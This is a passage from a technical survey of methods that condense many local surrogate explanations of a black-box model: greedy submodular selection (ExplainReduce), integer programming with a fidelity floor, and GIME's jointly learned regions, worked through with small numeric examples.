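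For the loss, it is enough to look at one input. Let $M_S$ be the lowest loss that any surrogate in $S$ has on it, let $M_T$ be the same for $T$, and let $\ell_v$ be the loss of $v$. Adding $v$ to $S$ lowers the loss on this input by

$$\max(0,\;M_S-\ell_v)$$

and adding it to $T$ lowers the loss by $\max(0,\,M_T-\ell_v)$. $T$ contains every surrogate in $S$, so $M_T$ is no higher than $M_S$, and the reduction for $T$ is no larger. This holds for each input, so it also holds for the average. In the six-input example, adding B to {C} lowers the mean loss by 0.45, but adding it to {A, C} lowers it by only 0.167, because A has already dealt with inputs 2 and 3.

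The reduction in loss is therefore submodular and monotone. The balanced objective is a nonnegative weighted sum of coverage and loss reduction, so it is too.

### The guarantee

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient algorithm always succeeds. LIME's pick and ExplainReduce both rely on a 1978 theorem, which guarantees that a greedy algorithm gets at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any monotone submodular function that is zero for the empty set.

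The proof is short. At any step, compare the value of the current set with that of the best set of $K$ surrogates, and call the difference the gap. Adding all $K$ of the best surrogates to the current set would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least as much as the gain from adding them together. At least one of them must therefore close $1/K$ of the gap by itself. The greedy algorithm takes the surrogate with the largest gain, so it also closes at least $1/K$ of the gap, and at most $1-1/K$ of it remains. After $K$ steps, the value is at least

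$$1-\left(\frac{K-1}{K}\right)^{K}$$

times the best possible value. This share is 75% for two surrogates and 67% for five, and it falls towards 63% as the budget grows. For every $K$, there are problems on which the algorithm does no better than this.

In the six-input example, the algorithm covered five of six inputs, or 83% of the best possible coverage, which is above the guaranteed 75%.

A better guarantee takes more computation. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) analyses algorithms that try every possible starting set of $q$ items and complete each one greedily. With a budget of five, trying each surrogate as the starting point raises the guaranteed share from 67% to 75%, and trying each pair raises it to 82%. However, each extra item in the starting set multiplies the work by roughly the size of the pool. Nemhauser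 and Wolsey prove that no algorithm with the same order of running time can guarantee a larger share. In the six-input example, trying each surrogate as the starting point solves the problem exactly, because the greedy step after B picks C.

### A small loss is not guaranteed

For minimum loss, the guarantee applies to the reduction in loss, not to the loss that remains. If $S_g$ is the greedy set and $S^*$ the best one, then

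$$\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L(S_g)\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac1e\right)\bigl(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L(S^*)\bigr)$$

If the starting loss in the six-input example is 0.9, the best set removes all of it and the greedy set removes $0.9-0.167=0.733$, or 81%, which comfortably meets the guarantee. But the greedy set leaves a loss of 0.167 where zero was possible, so the ratio of its loss to the best loss is infinite.

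Rearranging the inequality shows how weak it is as a statement about the loss itself:

$$\mathcal L(S_g)\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal L_0}{e}+\left(1-\frac1e\right)\mathcal L(S^*)$$

Even if a perfect set exists, the greedy set may still have more than a third of the starting loss. A user who needs surrogates with a small average error therefore has to check that error directly.

The percentage also depends on the starting loss $\mathcal L(\varnothing)$, which someone has to choose because an empty set has no surrogates from which to take a lowest loss. If we set it to 9 in the example instead of 0.9, the same greedy set removes 98% of the starting loss. For minimum loss, $\mathcal L_0$ affects only the reported percentage. In the balanced objective, it also affects which surrogates the algorithm chooses, because the loss reduction is divided by it. Raising $\mathcal L_0$ therefore works like giving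 more weight to coverage.

A starting loss that is too low invalidates the guarantee. If we set it to 0.2, adding the first surrogate, A, to the empty set appears to raise the mean loss to 0.333, so the function is no longer monotone. The greedy set then reduces the loss by only 0.033, which is 17% of the 0.2 reduction that the best set achieves.

Seppäläinen and colleagues require the starting loss to be no lower than the average loss of any set, and suggest using the loss of a single model. The example shows that this requirement is not quite enough. The highest average loss of any set is 0.45, the loss of B or C alone. If we start from 0.45, the greedy set removes 0.283 of it, or 63%, which is less than the 75% guaranteed for two surrogates. The guarantee fails because returns no longer diminish at the start. Adding B to the empty set does not reduce the loss, but adding it to {C} reduces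 the loss by 0.45.

To be safe, the empty set's loss on each input (the starting loss) needs to be at least as high as any candidate's loss on that input, which means 0.9 in the example. The Hellinger distance is never more than 1, so a starting loss of 1 always works for classifiers that return probabilities. Squared error has no upper limit, so one very inaccurate surrogate in the pool can raise the starting loss so much that the guarantee means very little. Starting from a single global model works if every input can continue to use that model, but the model is then effectively an extra surrogate on top of the budget.

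### The link with the k-median problem

The minimum-loss objective has the same form as the k-median problem from operations research, in which a planner chooses sites for $k$ warehouses to minimise the average distance from each customer to the nearest warehouse. The surrogates correspond to the possible sites, the inputs to the customers and the losses to the distances. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1981), in *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions*, mention a location problem as a well-known special case of submodular maximisation.

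The k-median problem is NP-hard, but efficient algorithms can guarantee a solution within a fixed multiple of the best one when the distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Losses don't have to obey this inequality. In the example, the route from A to input 2 to B to input 1 has a length of $0.05+0+0=0.05$, but the direct distance, A's loss on input 1, is 0.9.

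For losses in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a loss within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose every loss is either 0 or 1. A set of $K$ surrogates has zero loss exactly when every input has a surrogate in the set with zero loss on it. Deciding whether such a set exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. Since any multiple of zero is zero, an algorithm with this guarantee would have to return a set with zero loss whenever one exists, so it would solve set cover.

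A better proof therefore could not extend the greedy guarantee beyond the reduction in loss. The hardness result applies to worst-case loss matrices, though, and matrices from real surrogates may be much easier to handle.

### Greedy sets compared with the best ones

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm's results with exact solutions on four datasets to see how much worse they were in practice. They used 100 inputs and pools of 100 LIME surrogates, from which about 75 million sets of five can be chosen.

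| Measure on the known inputs | Greedy result divided by the best possible |
|---|---|
| Coverage, maximum-coverage objective | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Coverage, balanced objective | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Average loss, minimum-loss objective | 1.25 to 2.08 |
| Average loss, balanced objective | 1.43 to 1.85 |

The greedy algorithm achieved nearly the best possible coverage, far more than the 67% of it that is guaranteed. The best sets of five surrogates covered between 80% and 87% of the inputs. The greedy sets were at most two percentage points behind with the maximum-coverage objective and at most four with the balanced one, so a better algorithm could not have helped much. Covering more inputs than the best sets did would have taken a larger budget, a better pool or a looser tolerance.

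Greedy selection does less well on average loss. On one dataset, its loss was on average 2.08 times the lowest possible loss. This figure exaggerates the gap because it averages the ratios from repeated runs. The average losses were 0.21 for the greedy sets and 0.17 for the best ones, a ratio of about 1.2. In some runs the best loss was probably close to zero, so even a small absolute difference gave a large ratio, as in the six-input example. The losses also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Seppäläinen and colleagues report that the differences from the exact solutions largely disappeared on unseen inputs, so finding the exact minimum on the known ones may bring little benefit.

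These checks are small, and all of them use LIME. They don't show how close the greedy algorithm comes to the best set when the pool contains 500 surrogates, which is the default in the later experiments.

### Recovering known surrogates

With real data, nobody knows which surrogates a good method should find. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore also generated artificial data in four clusters, each with its own linear model and random noise. They made a pool with SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients at points around an input, and selected four surrogates by maximum coverage. The selected surrogates had coefficients close to those of the linear models that generated the data. Most test inputs also received the surrogate for their cluster. Seppäläinen and colleagues attribute the few mistakes to noise in the data and to the greedy algorithm being approximate.

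This is a useful check that selection can find real structure, but it is an easy one because the data consisted of four linear pieces and the budget was also four.

### Four surrogates for particle jets

A more realistic case comes from particle physics. Proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider can produce quarks and gluons, each of which decays into a spray of particles called a jet. Seppäläinen and colleagues trained a random forest to tell quark jets from gluon jets, using about 266,000 simulated jets with seven features each. They fitted 500 SLISEMAP surrogates, each a logistic regression, and used the balanced objective to select four.

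Physicists expect gluon jets to be wider than quark jets. One of the four surrogates has large positive coefficients for two measures of width, so it gives wider jets a higher probability of being gluon jets. Another has negative coefficients for the jet's momentum and for a measure of how closely that momentum follows the direction of the jet. High values of both indicate a quark jet, which also agrees with theory.

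In an earlier study of the same kind of data, the group sorted SLISEMAP surrogates into five clusters and interpreted the average of each cluster. The four selected surrogates were similar to those averages. Selection has the advantage of returning surrogates from the pool, each with a known loss on every input, while an average of several surrogates may not fit any input particularly well.

The agreement with theory is encouraging, but it was judged from coefficients on a chart rather than measured. It also depends on the random forest having learned the right physics, because faithful surrogates should disagree with the theory if the forest learned something false.

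It is also harder to say where each surrogate applies. The surrogate with large coefficients for width was assigned both the jets that the forest gave the highest probability of being quark jets and those it gave the highest probability of being gluon jets. This may be because a logistic regression with large coefficients gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so best-fit assignment matches it with the inputs for which $f$ also gives extreme probabilities. In that case, the jets are grouped by how extreme their predicted probabilities are rather than by their features. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that ExplainReduce selects surrogates by their losses, without regard to where their inputs lie. They suggest arranging the inputs on a map so that those with the same surrogate form continuous regions.

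### How much the settings matter

In ExplainReduce, the user chooses an objective, a tolerance and, for the balanced objective, a weight. On a dataset of gas-turbine sensor readings, the maximum-coverage objective reached high coverage of the known inputs with the fewest surrogates, as expected, but the balanced objective was almost as good. The two objectives that account for the loss did slightly better on instability, which is the loss of a surrogate on the nearest neighbours of its input. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend the balanced objective because it did well on fidelity, coverage and instability.

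With a pool of 500 and a budget of six, changing $\lambda$ had a negligible effect on the results, just as changing the tolerance hardly affected fidelity. The effect of $\lambda$ was probably small because a surrogate that brings many inputs within the tolerance usually lowers the average loss too. In the six-input example, the algorithm chooses A first for every value of $\lambda$, because A is better than B and C on both coverage and average loss. The value of $\lambda$ probably matters more when a few inputs have very large losses, or when the budget is so small that the algorithm has to choose between covering many inputs and avoiding a few large errors.

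### Running times against rival methods

Seppäläinen and colleagues compared ExplainReduce with LIME's submodular pick and two other methods. The method by Li, Cummings and Mintz uses integer programming, a general technique for solving selection problems exactly. GLocalX merges local rules into a smaller set that describes the whole model. On the same hardware, ExplainReduce and submodular pick selected their surrogates in a few seconds, while the other two methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

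Someone has to build the pool before selecting from it, and this also takes time. At LIME's reported speeds, building a pool of 500 surrogates takes up to 25 minutes for a random forest and about three and a half days for the Inception image network. Saving some minutes in the selection therefore matters a good deal for the random forest but hardly at all for Inception. It matters most when a user tries several budgets or tolerances on the same pool, because the selection is repeated each time while the losses are computed only once.

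On the Adult census data, ExplainReduce with the balanced objective matched or beat the other methods on both average loss and coverage of the known inputs. It also did so on most of the other datasets, although GLocalX was slightly better on one of simulated telescope readings. Not all methods could be compared in every setting, because submodular pick was available only for LIME surrogates, the integer-programming method works only for classification, and GLocalX works only for classification with rules.

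The advantage also comes partly from the choice of metrics, because the comparison scored every method on loss and on coverage by loss tolerance, which ExplainReduce directly optimises. Submodular pick optimises the coverage of features, and the method by Li and colleagues optimises coverage by distance, subject to a minimum fidelity for every chosen surrogate. The results show that a user who wants low loss on the known inputs should optimise it directly. The balanced objective doesn't address the needs of a user who wants to find suspicious features or needs a guarantee for each surrogate separately.

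## Exact selection with a minimum fidelity

A set of surrogates with a low average loss can still contain one that is wrong for most of the inputs around it. Li and colleagues exclude such surrogates with a fidelity floor, which requires each chosen surrogate to agree with $f$ on at least a minimum share of the inputs in its ball. Their method looks for at most $K$ surrogates that meet the floor and whose balls together contain as many known inputs as possible. They use integer programming instead of adding surrogates greedily. In integer programming, a solver finds the best whole-number values for a set of variables, subject to linear constraints.

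### Building the programme

Their preprint, first posted as *Locally Interpretable Predictions of Parkinson's Disease Progression* (2020), sets out the formulation. It needs two facts about every pair of surrogate $i$ and known input $x_j$, both of which a computer can work out in advance. Let $b_{ij}$ be 1 if $x_j$ lies in the ball of surrogate $i$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if $g_i(x_j)=f(x_j)$. Otherwise they are 0. The solver then sets three kinds of variable, each of which is 0 or 1:

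- $s_i$ is 1 if surrogate $i$ is chosen.
- $y_j$ is 1 if input $j$ counts as covered.
- $z_{ij}$ is 1 if input $j$ counts as covered by surrogate $i$.

In simplified notation, the solver maximises $\sum_j y_j$, the number of covered inputs, under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\sum_i s_i\le K$ | The set stays within the budget |
| $z_{ij}\le b_{ij}\,s_i$ | A surrogate can cover an input only if it is chosen and the input is in its ball |
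| $y_j\le\sum_i z_{ij}$ | An input counts as covered only if at least one surrogate covers it |
| $\sum_j a_{ij}z_{ij}\ \ge\ \varphi\sum_j z_{ij}$ | Surrogate $i$ meets the fidelity floor $\varphi$ |

The floor starts out as a condition on the worst surrogate in the set:

$$\min_{i:\,s_i=1}\ \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}z_{ij}}{\sum_j z_{ij}}\ \ge\ \varphi$$

The lowest ratio is at least $\varphi$ exactly when every ratio is, so the minimum can be replaced by one constraint per surrogate. A ratio of variables isn't linear, but multiplying both sides by the denominator removes the division and gives the last row of the table. Moving everything to one side makes the constraint easier to read:

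$$\sum_j (a_{ij}-\varphi)\,z_{ij}\ \ge\ 0$$

With a floor of 90%, each agreement adds 0.1 to this sum and each disagreement subtracts 0.9, so a surrogate needs nine agreements to offset one disagreement. If a surrogate isn't chosen, all its $z_{ij}$ are zero and the constraint holds automatically.

Solvers usually begin by letting the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper limit on coverage. They then split the problem in two by fixing one variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and repeat this within each branch. The solver drops a branch if its upper limit is no higher than the coverage of the best whole-number solution found so far. Once no branches remain, no better solution can exist. Proving this takes time, and the integer programme was far slower than greedy selection in the comparison by Seppäläinen and colleagues.

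### A case small enough to check by hand

Take ten inputs, numbered 1 to 10 along a line, a budget of two and a floor of 80%. The pool contains three surrogates:

| Surrogate | Centre and radius | Inputs in its ball | Wrong on | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, radius 2 | 1–5 | 5 | 80% |
| Q | 7, radius 3 | 4–10 | 9 and 10 | 71% |
| R | 7, radius 1 | 6–8 | none | 100% |

P has four agreements and one disagreement, so its sum is $4\times0.2-0.8=0$ and it just passes. Q has five agreements and two disagreements, so its sum is $5\times0.2-2\times0.8=-0.6$ and it fails. R passes easily. P and Q together would cover all ten inputs, but because Q fails, the best permitted set is P and R, which covers eight.

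### A gap in the fidelity constraint

This calculation counted every input in each ball, as the definition of fidelity requires, but the constraints do not ensure this. They prevent $z_{ij}$ from being 1 outside the ball of a chosen surrogate, but do not force it to be 1 inside.

A solver can therefore choose Q and set its $z$ for input 10 to zero. Q then counts as having five agreements and one disagreement, a fidelity of 83%, so it passes. P and Q count as covering nine inputs, more than the eight covered by P and R, so the solver returns P and Q even though this set violates the minimum fidelity.

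Larger balls allow worse violations. Suppose a surrogate agrees with $f$ on only 45 of the 100 inputs in its ball. The solver can count those 45 and five of the errors, which gives a fidelity of exactly 90%, and ignore the other 50 errors. A reader can't tell which new inputs to ignore without knowing $f(x)$.

The first two propositions of *Locally Interpretable Predictions of Parkinson's Disease Progression* already contain the gap. The preprint's full programme adds only the budget and the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1, so it doesn't close the gap. The reported fidelities are still correct if Li and colleagues measured agreement over the whole balls after selecting the surrogates.

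The repair is to replace $z_{ij}\le b_{ij}s_i$ with an equality:

$$z_{ij}=b_{ij}\,s_i$$

Choosing a surrogate then means counting every input in its ball. This also makes the problem much simpler than it looks. Because the balls are given in advance, the fidelity of each surrogate is a fixed number that doesn't depend on which others are chosen. The floor constraint therefore only rules out surrogates whose fidelity is below $\varphi$, and a user can delete those from the pool before starting the solver. What remains is to choose $K$ balls that contain as many inputs as possible:

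$$\max\ \sum_j y_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_j\le\sum_i b_{ij}s_i,\qquad \sum_i s_i\le K$$

With 500 surrogates and 500 inputs, this removes all 250,000 $z$ variables and leaves 1,000 others. The problem is still NP-hard, but its objective is submodular and monotone, so the greedy algorithm is again guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best coverage. Guaranteeing a minimum fidelity on the known inputs therefore doesn't require integer programming, but a solver can find the set with the highest coverage and prove that no other set does better.

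### Tests on Parkinson's disease and geriatric mobility

Li and colleagues tested the method on two healthcare datasets. One comes from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, a study that follows people with the disease over several years. The researchers clustered the patients by how their disease progressed, then trained a random forest, the black box, to predict a patient's cluster from the initial screening data. A clinician can use the prediction to see how the patient's symptoms are likely to develop, and has to be able to explain that prediction to the patient. The other dataset, from the public repository at the University of California, Irvine, concerns the mobility of older people. The black box there was also a random forest.

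Li and colleagues designed the local explanation method that produced the surrogates. It uses an information filter to remove uninformative features before fitting each surrogate. Such filters commonly rank features by their mutual information with the output, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the output. This is usually quick and keeps the surrogates short. However, a filter that scores features one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. If $f$ returns 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips is heads, neither flip alone reduces uncertainty about the output, although together they determine it.

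Li and colleagues report that their aggregated surrogates had higher fidelity and coverage than other ways of combining local surrogates. In the multi-class cases, where $f$ chooses between more than two labels, their sets reached a fidelity of about 90% and covered 40 to 50% of the inputs, while global surrogates reached about 70% but covered every input. The abstract of the published paper gives both fidelity figures but not the coverage.

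### Two points on a trade-off

In the preprint's abstract, the team suggest that their approach may Pareto-dominate existing techniques, meaning that it is at least as good on both fidelity and coverage and better on one of them. A set with higher fidelity and lower coverage than a global surrogate does not Pareto-dominate it. The two results are different points on a trade-off, and the floor determines where on that trade-off a set lies. The ten-input example, with every input in each ball counted, shows this on a small scale:

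| Floor | Best set | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 71% | P and Q | 10 |
| 72% to 80% | P and R | 8 |
| 81% to 100% | R | 3 |

Every row shows the best possible result for its minimum fidelity. Someone who compared only the fidelities would prefer R alone, which explains three inputs out of ten.

To apply the reported figures to 1,000 patients, suppose the local set covers 450 of them and gives the same label as $f$ for 90% of those, or 405. It gives the wrong label for the other 45 and leaves 550 patients without an explanation. The global surrogate matches $f$ for 700 patients and is wrong for 300. The local set therefore makes far fewer errors but also gives far fewer correct explanations.

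The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong explanation is. If each correct explanation is worth 1, each missing one 0 and each wrong one $-c$, the local set is worth $405-45c$ and the global surrogate $700-300c$. The local set is therefore better when $c$ is above about 1.16, meaning that a wrong explanation does over about 16% more harm than a correct one does good.

A user could also combine the two by using the global surrogate for the 550 uncovered patients. If the global surrogate matches $f$ for 70% of patients both inside and outside the balls, the combination matches $f$ for $405+385=790$ patients. But the balls may contain mostly easy cases. If 405 of the global surrogate's 700 matches are among the 450 covered patients, only 295 are among the others, and the combination matches $f$ for 700 patients, the same number as the global surrogate alone. A fair test of the local surrogates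 would therefore compare them with the global one on the same covered inputs.

### When a guaranteed minimum is worth the missing explanations

A floor on the average fidelity would leave fewer inputs unexplained than a floor on each surrogate, because strong surrogates could make up for weak ones. In the ten-input example, P and Q are right in nine of the twelve cases (75%) where an input lies in one of their balls. A 75% floor on the average would allow both to be chosen, covering all ten inputs, while the same floor on each surrogate excludes Q and leaves inputs 9 and 10 without an explanation.

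Losing Q matters little for those two inputs, since Q is wrong on both. For inputs 4 to 8, Q would have been better than no surrogate, but P and R already cover them, although P is wrong on input 5. The separate floor does more harm when a surrogate slightly below it is the only one available for a large group of inputs.

The same values as before suggest how high the floor should be. A surrogate that agrees with $f$ on a share $p$ of the inputs in its ball is worth showing to people who would otherwise have no explanation if

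$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

This threshold is 50% when a wrong explanation does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 90% when $c=9$. A 90% threshold may be reasonable for a clinician who uses the explanation to obtain a patient's informed consent, since the clinician can admit that there is no reliable explanation but may not notice a false one. It makes less sense for an engineer looking for faults in $f$, because the uncovered inputs may be where $f$ behaves in the most complicated way, and a rough explanation of them could be more useful than none.

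Even with all inputs counted, a minimum fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate is reliable for every patient. A surrogate that is right for 90% of the 100 patients in its ball could be wrong for all ten who have a rare symptom. The method also maximises the number of patients covered, so it favours balls in crowded parts of the data and may leave people with unusual symptoms without an explanation.

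When balls overlap, a summary can also be less accurate than each of its surrogates. Suppose two balls contain ten inputs each and share nine, and each surrogate is wrong on a different shared input. Both surrogates have a fidelity of 90%. But if a reader explains each of those two inputs with the surrogate that is wrong on it, only nine of the eleven explanations are right, or 82%.

Small balls also make the floor less reliable. Suppose a surrogate agrees with $f$ on 80% of all possible inputs in its ball, but the ball contains only ten known ones. The surrogate has a 38% chance of agreeing on at least nine of them, which would meet a 90% floor. With 100 known inputs, the chance of meeting the floor is below 1%. A large pool is likely to contain many surrogates that pass by luck, so it would be sensible to query $f$ at more points inside the chosen balls.

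### Distances, radii and labels

Both coverage and the floor depend on a distance measure, and there is no natural way to measure distance between patients. Suppose one patient differs from the centre of a ball by five years of age, and another by ten points on a symptom scale. With a radius of six, the ball contains only the first patient. If age is recorded in months, the first patient is 60 units away and the ball contains neither. Putting all features on a common scale avoids this problem, but it gives irrelevant features as much influence on the distance as the ones $f$ uses.

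The programme selects surrogates but doesn't adjust their radii. In the ten-input example, suppose that Q and R are the same surrogate with different radii. A radius of 3 is too large to meet the 80% floor, and a radius of 1 covers only three inputs. A radius of 2 would cover inputs 5 to 9 with one error, which gives a fidelity of exactly 80%. Together with P, the surrogate would then cover nine inputs instead of eight. The solver can choose this radius if the pool includes several copies of each surrogate with different radii. This makes the pool larger but requires no change to the programme.

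The method is designed for classification because it measures fidelity by whether the surrogate and $f$ give the same label. Where $f$ hardly varies, a surrogate that always returns the most common label can therefore meet a high minimum fidelity, and maximising coverage favours large balls with such surrogates.

Nothing in the optimisation itself rules out regression, which ExplainReduce already handles. One option is to set $a_{ij}$ to 1 when the loss $\ell_{ij}$ of surrogate $i$ on input $j$ is within a tolerance. Another is to replace the floor with an upper limit $\tau$ on each surrogate's average loss in its ball:

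$$\sum_j \ell_{ij}\,z_{ij}\ \le\ \tau\sum_j z_{ij}$$

This constraint is also linear, and it also needs $z_{ij}=b_{ij}s_i$ so that the solver can't leave out the inputs with the largest losses.

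## Learning the surrogates and their regions together

ExplainReduce and the integer programme both select from a pool of finished surrogates without adjusting them, so the quality of the pool limits the quality of the selection. The alternative is to start without a pool and learn $K$ surrogates together with the regions where they apply. Clustering offers two easy ways to do this, but both have faults that justify the extra effort of a joint method.

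### Clustering first or explaining first

Gao and colleagues built both versions as baselines for GIME. Cluster-then-explain uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the inputs into $K$ groups, then fits one surrogate to each group. K-means places $K$ centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps.

K-means uses only the inputs, so its groups don't depend on $f$. If $f(x)=|x|$ again, but the inputs are spread evenly from $-1$ to $3$, two centres settle at 0 and 2, with the boundary at 1. The right group gets the exact line $x$, but the left group runs from $-1$ to $1$ and gets the same useless flat line as before. A boundary at zero would have given two exact lines.

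K-means can produce even less useful regions when the data include features that $f$ ignores. In the $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ example, suppose the irrelevant fourth feature varies far more than the other three. K-means with three centres then divides the inputs along that feature. Within each group, the three relevant features vary just as they do in the whole dataset, so the best linear surrogate for every group is the global surrogate, which gives each of those features a weight of one third.

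Explain-then-cluster fits a local surrogate at every input, clusters the surrogates by their coefficients and shows the average of each cluster. This takes $f$ into account, but surrogates with similar coefficients are not always interchangeable. For example, a zigzag $f$ might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, fall back to 0 at $x=2$ and rise to 1 again at $x=3$. Its local surrogates are $x$, $2-x$ and $x-2$. With a budget of two, clustering groups $x$ with $x-2$ because they have the same slope. Their average, $x-1$, is off by 1 at every input in the group, although $f$ only varies between 0 and 1.

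That group has no usable region either. It consists of two separate stretches with the other group between them. Both groups have their centre at 1.5, so a reader who assigns new inputs to the nearest centre cannot tell the groups apart.

### From hard groups to memberships

GIME starts from an objective that fits the groups and the surrogates together. Each surrogate is a linear model without a constant term, $g_k(x)=\theta_k\cdot x$. Its loss around a known input $x_i$ is the same weighted sum that LIME uses:

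$$\ell_k(x_i)=\sum_{x'\in N(x_i)}\omega(x_i,x')\,\bigl(f(x')-\theta_k\cdot x'\bigr)^2$$

Let $o_{ik}$ be 1 if input $i$ belongs to group $k$ and 0 otherwise. With hard groups, the task is

$$\min_{\theta,\,o}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}o_{ik}\,\ell_k(x_i)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Omega(\theta_k)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k}o_{ik}=1$$

For any fixed surrogates, the solution assigns each input the surrogate with the lowest loss around it. This is best-fit assignment with the loss measured over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

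The groups still cover only the known inputs, so a new input has no group. A user could solve the problem again with the new input included, but that requires using the outputs of $f$ at and around it, which Gao and colleagues call data leakage. The user could also guess that the new input belongs with known inputs that look similar, but this relies again on the assumption behind cluster-then-explain.

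GIME therefore replaces $o_{ik}$ with a probability that anyone can compute from $x$ alone. It describes region $k$ by a distribution $p(x\mid\psi_k)$, whose parameters $\psi_k$ say where the region lies. If no region is more likely than another beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the membership

$$p_k(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\psi_k)}{\sum_{j}p(x\mid\psi_j)}$$

and the objective becomes the expected loss:

$$J(\theta,\psi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x_i)\,\ell_k(x_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{k}\Omega(\theta_k)+\lambda_2\,\Omega(\psi)$$

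The last term penalises regions that are hard for people to understand. A user who prefers large regions can also give them a higher prior probability.

In GIME, the memberships of each input add up to one, so its loss always counts in full. Li and colleagues' method can leave difficult inputs outside every ball, but GIME has to assign them to surrogates. This keeps training from ignoring unusual inputs, though some surrogate may fit its other inputs less well as a result.

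### Fitting by turns

The surrogates depend on the regions and the regions on the surrogates, so GIME improves them alternately:

1. Group the known inputs with K-means and fit a surrogate to each group.
2. Hold the surrogates fixed and adjust the regions by gradient descent, which changes their parameters in small steps that lower $J$.
3. Hold the regions fixed and refit the surrogates with LIME's Lasso procedure, weighting each input by its membership.
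4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Gao and colleagues found that this converged more reliably, and to better solutions, than adjusting everything at once by gradient descent.

The $|x|$ example with inputs from $-1$ to $3$ shows what the alternation adds. Suppose the groups are hard and each neighbourhood contains only its input. K-means again puts the boundary at 1. Without a constant term, the left group's surrogate is $0$ and the right group's is $x$. The line $x$ is exact for all positive inputs, but for negative inputs it is off by $2|x|$, while $0$ is off by only $|x|$. Step 2 therefore moves the boundary from 1 to 0, and step 3 changes the left surrogate from $0$ to $-x$, which brings the loss to zero after one round.

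The alternation starts from essentially the result of cluster-then-explain, and it may not escape from a bad starting point. Suppose K-means has split the $\max$ example along the irrelevant feature and produced three identical surrogates. Every input then has the same loss under all three, so moving the regions does not change the loss and gradient descent cannot improve them. With real data, slight differences between the surrogates would break the tie, but the result could depend on accidents of the sample. Running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest $J$ would be a sensible precaution.

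### Regions as directions

The remaining choice is the distribution that describes a region. Gao and colleagues want one that people can read, so it should involve few features. It also has to be flexible enough to separate the regions accurately, preferably by accounting for features that occur together.

Gao and colleagues raise two objections to using a Gaussian, which describes a region by an average input and a covariance matrix that records how the features vary together. First, a full covariance matrix for the 17,980 words in their newsgroup data contains more than 160 million separate numbers per region, and keeping only the diagonal discards the relationships between features. Second, if a region involves only some of the features, the matrix becomes singular and the Gaussian has no density.

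They use the von Mises-Fisher distribution instead, which describes inputs by their direction from the origin. It first scales every input to length one, so that all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere. Region $k$ has a central direction $\varphi_k$, also of length one, and the density falls as inputs point further away from it:

$$p(x\mid\varphi_k)=C(\tau)\exp\left(\tau\,\varphi_k\cdot\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

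The concentration $\tau$ controls how quickly the density falls, and $C(\tau)$ makes it integrate to one. GIME learns a single $\tau$ for all the regions, so $C(\tau)$ cancels and the membership is simply

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}},\qquad h_k(x)=\tau\,\varphi_k\cdot\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

For example, let region A have the direction $(1,0)$ and region B the direction $(0.6,0.8)$, with a concentration of 5. The input $(3,4)$ has length 5, so scaling turns it into $(0.6,0.8)$. Its score is $5\times0.6=3$ for A and $5\times(0.36+0.64)=5$ for B. The probability of B is

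$$\frac{e^5}{e^3+e^5}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx0.88$$

With a concentration of 1, the membership in surrogate B's region would be 0.60, and with 20 it would be above 0.999. The concentration changes how close the highest membership is to 1, but not which region has it. If surrogate A has a loss of 0.5 around this input and surrogate B a loss of 0.1, the input adds $0.12\times0.5+0.88\times0.1\approx0.15$ to the objective. A higher concentration would bring this closer to 0.1, but would also increase the loss for any input on the wrong side of a boundary.

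A reader can interpret a region from the largest entries of $\varphi_k$. A large positive entry means that inputs in the region tend to have high values of that feature, and a zero means the feature does not affect the region's score. Descriptions such as "American cars with many cylinders" come from these entries. In movie reviews, the largest group had words such as "plot", "ridiculous" and "horrible", which Gao and colleagues summarise as descriptions of the plot, while the next largest had more general words such as "movie", "love" and "worst".

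The case against Gaussian regions is weaker than it looks. A feature can drop out of the memberships without making any matrix singular, because it cancels from Bayes' rule when its mean and variance are the same in every region and it isn't correlated with the other features in any of them. The von Mises-Fisher score doesn't capture interactions between features, since it is a weighted sum of the scaled features. Its real advantage may be that it ignores the length of the feature vector, which suits text. Repeating a review's text doubles its word counts without changing its meaning, and GIME keeps it in the same region. Gao and colleagues report good results with this distribution, but their published comparison doesn't include GIME with Gaussian regions.

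### Every boundary passes through the origin

Ignoring length also restricts which regions GIME can learn. Two regions $k$ and $j$ meet where their scores are equal:

$$(\varphi_k-\varphi_j)\cdot x=0$$

This is a plane through the origin, or a line if there are two features. For A and B, the boundary is $x_1=2x_2$. The inputs $x$ and $2x$ lie on the same side of every such boundary, so they always share a surrogate. Giving each region its own concentration would allow curved boundaries, but $x$ and $2x$ would still share a surrogate because they are identical after scaling.

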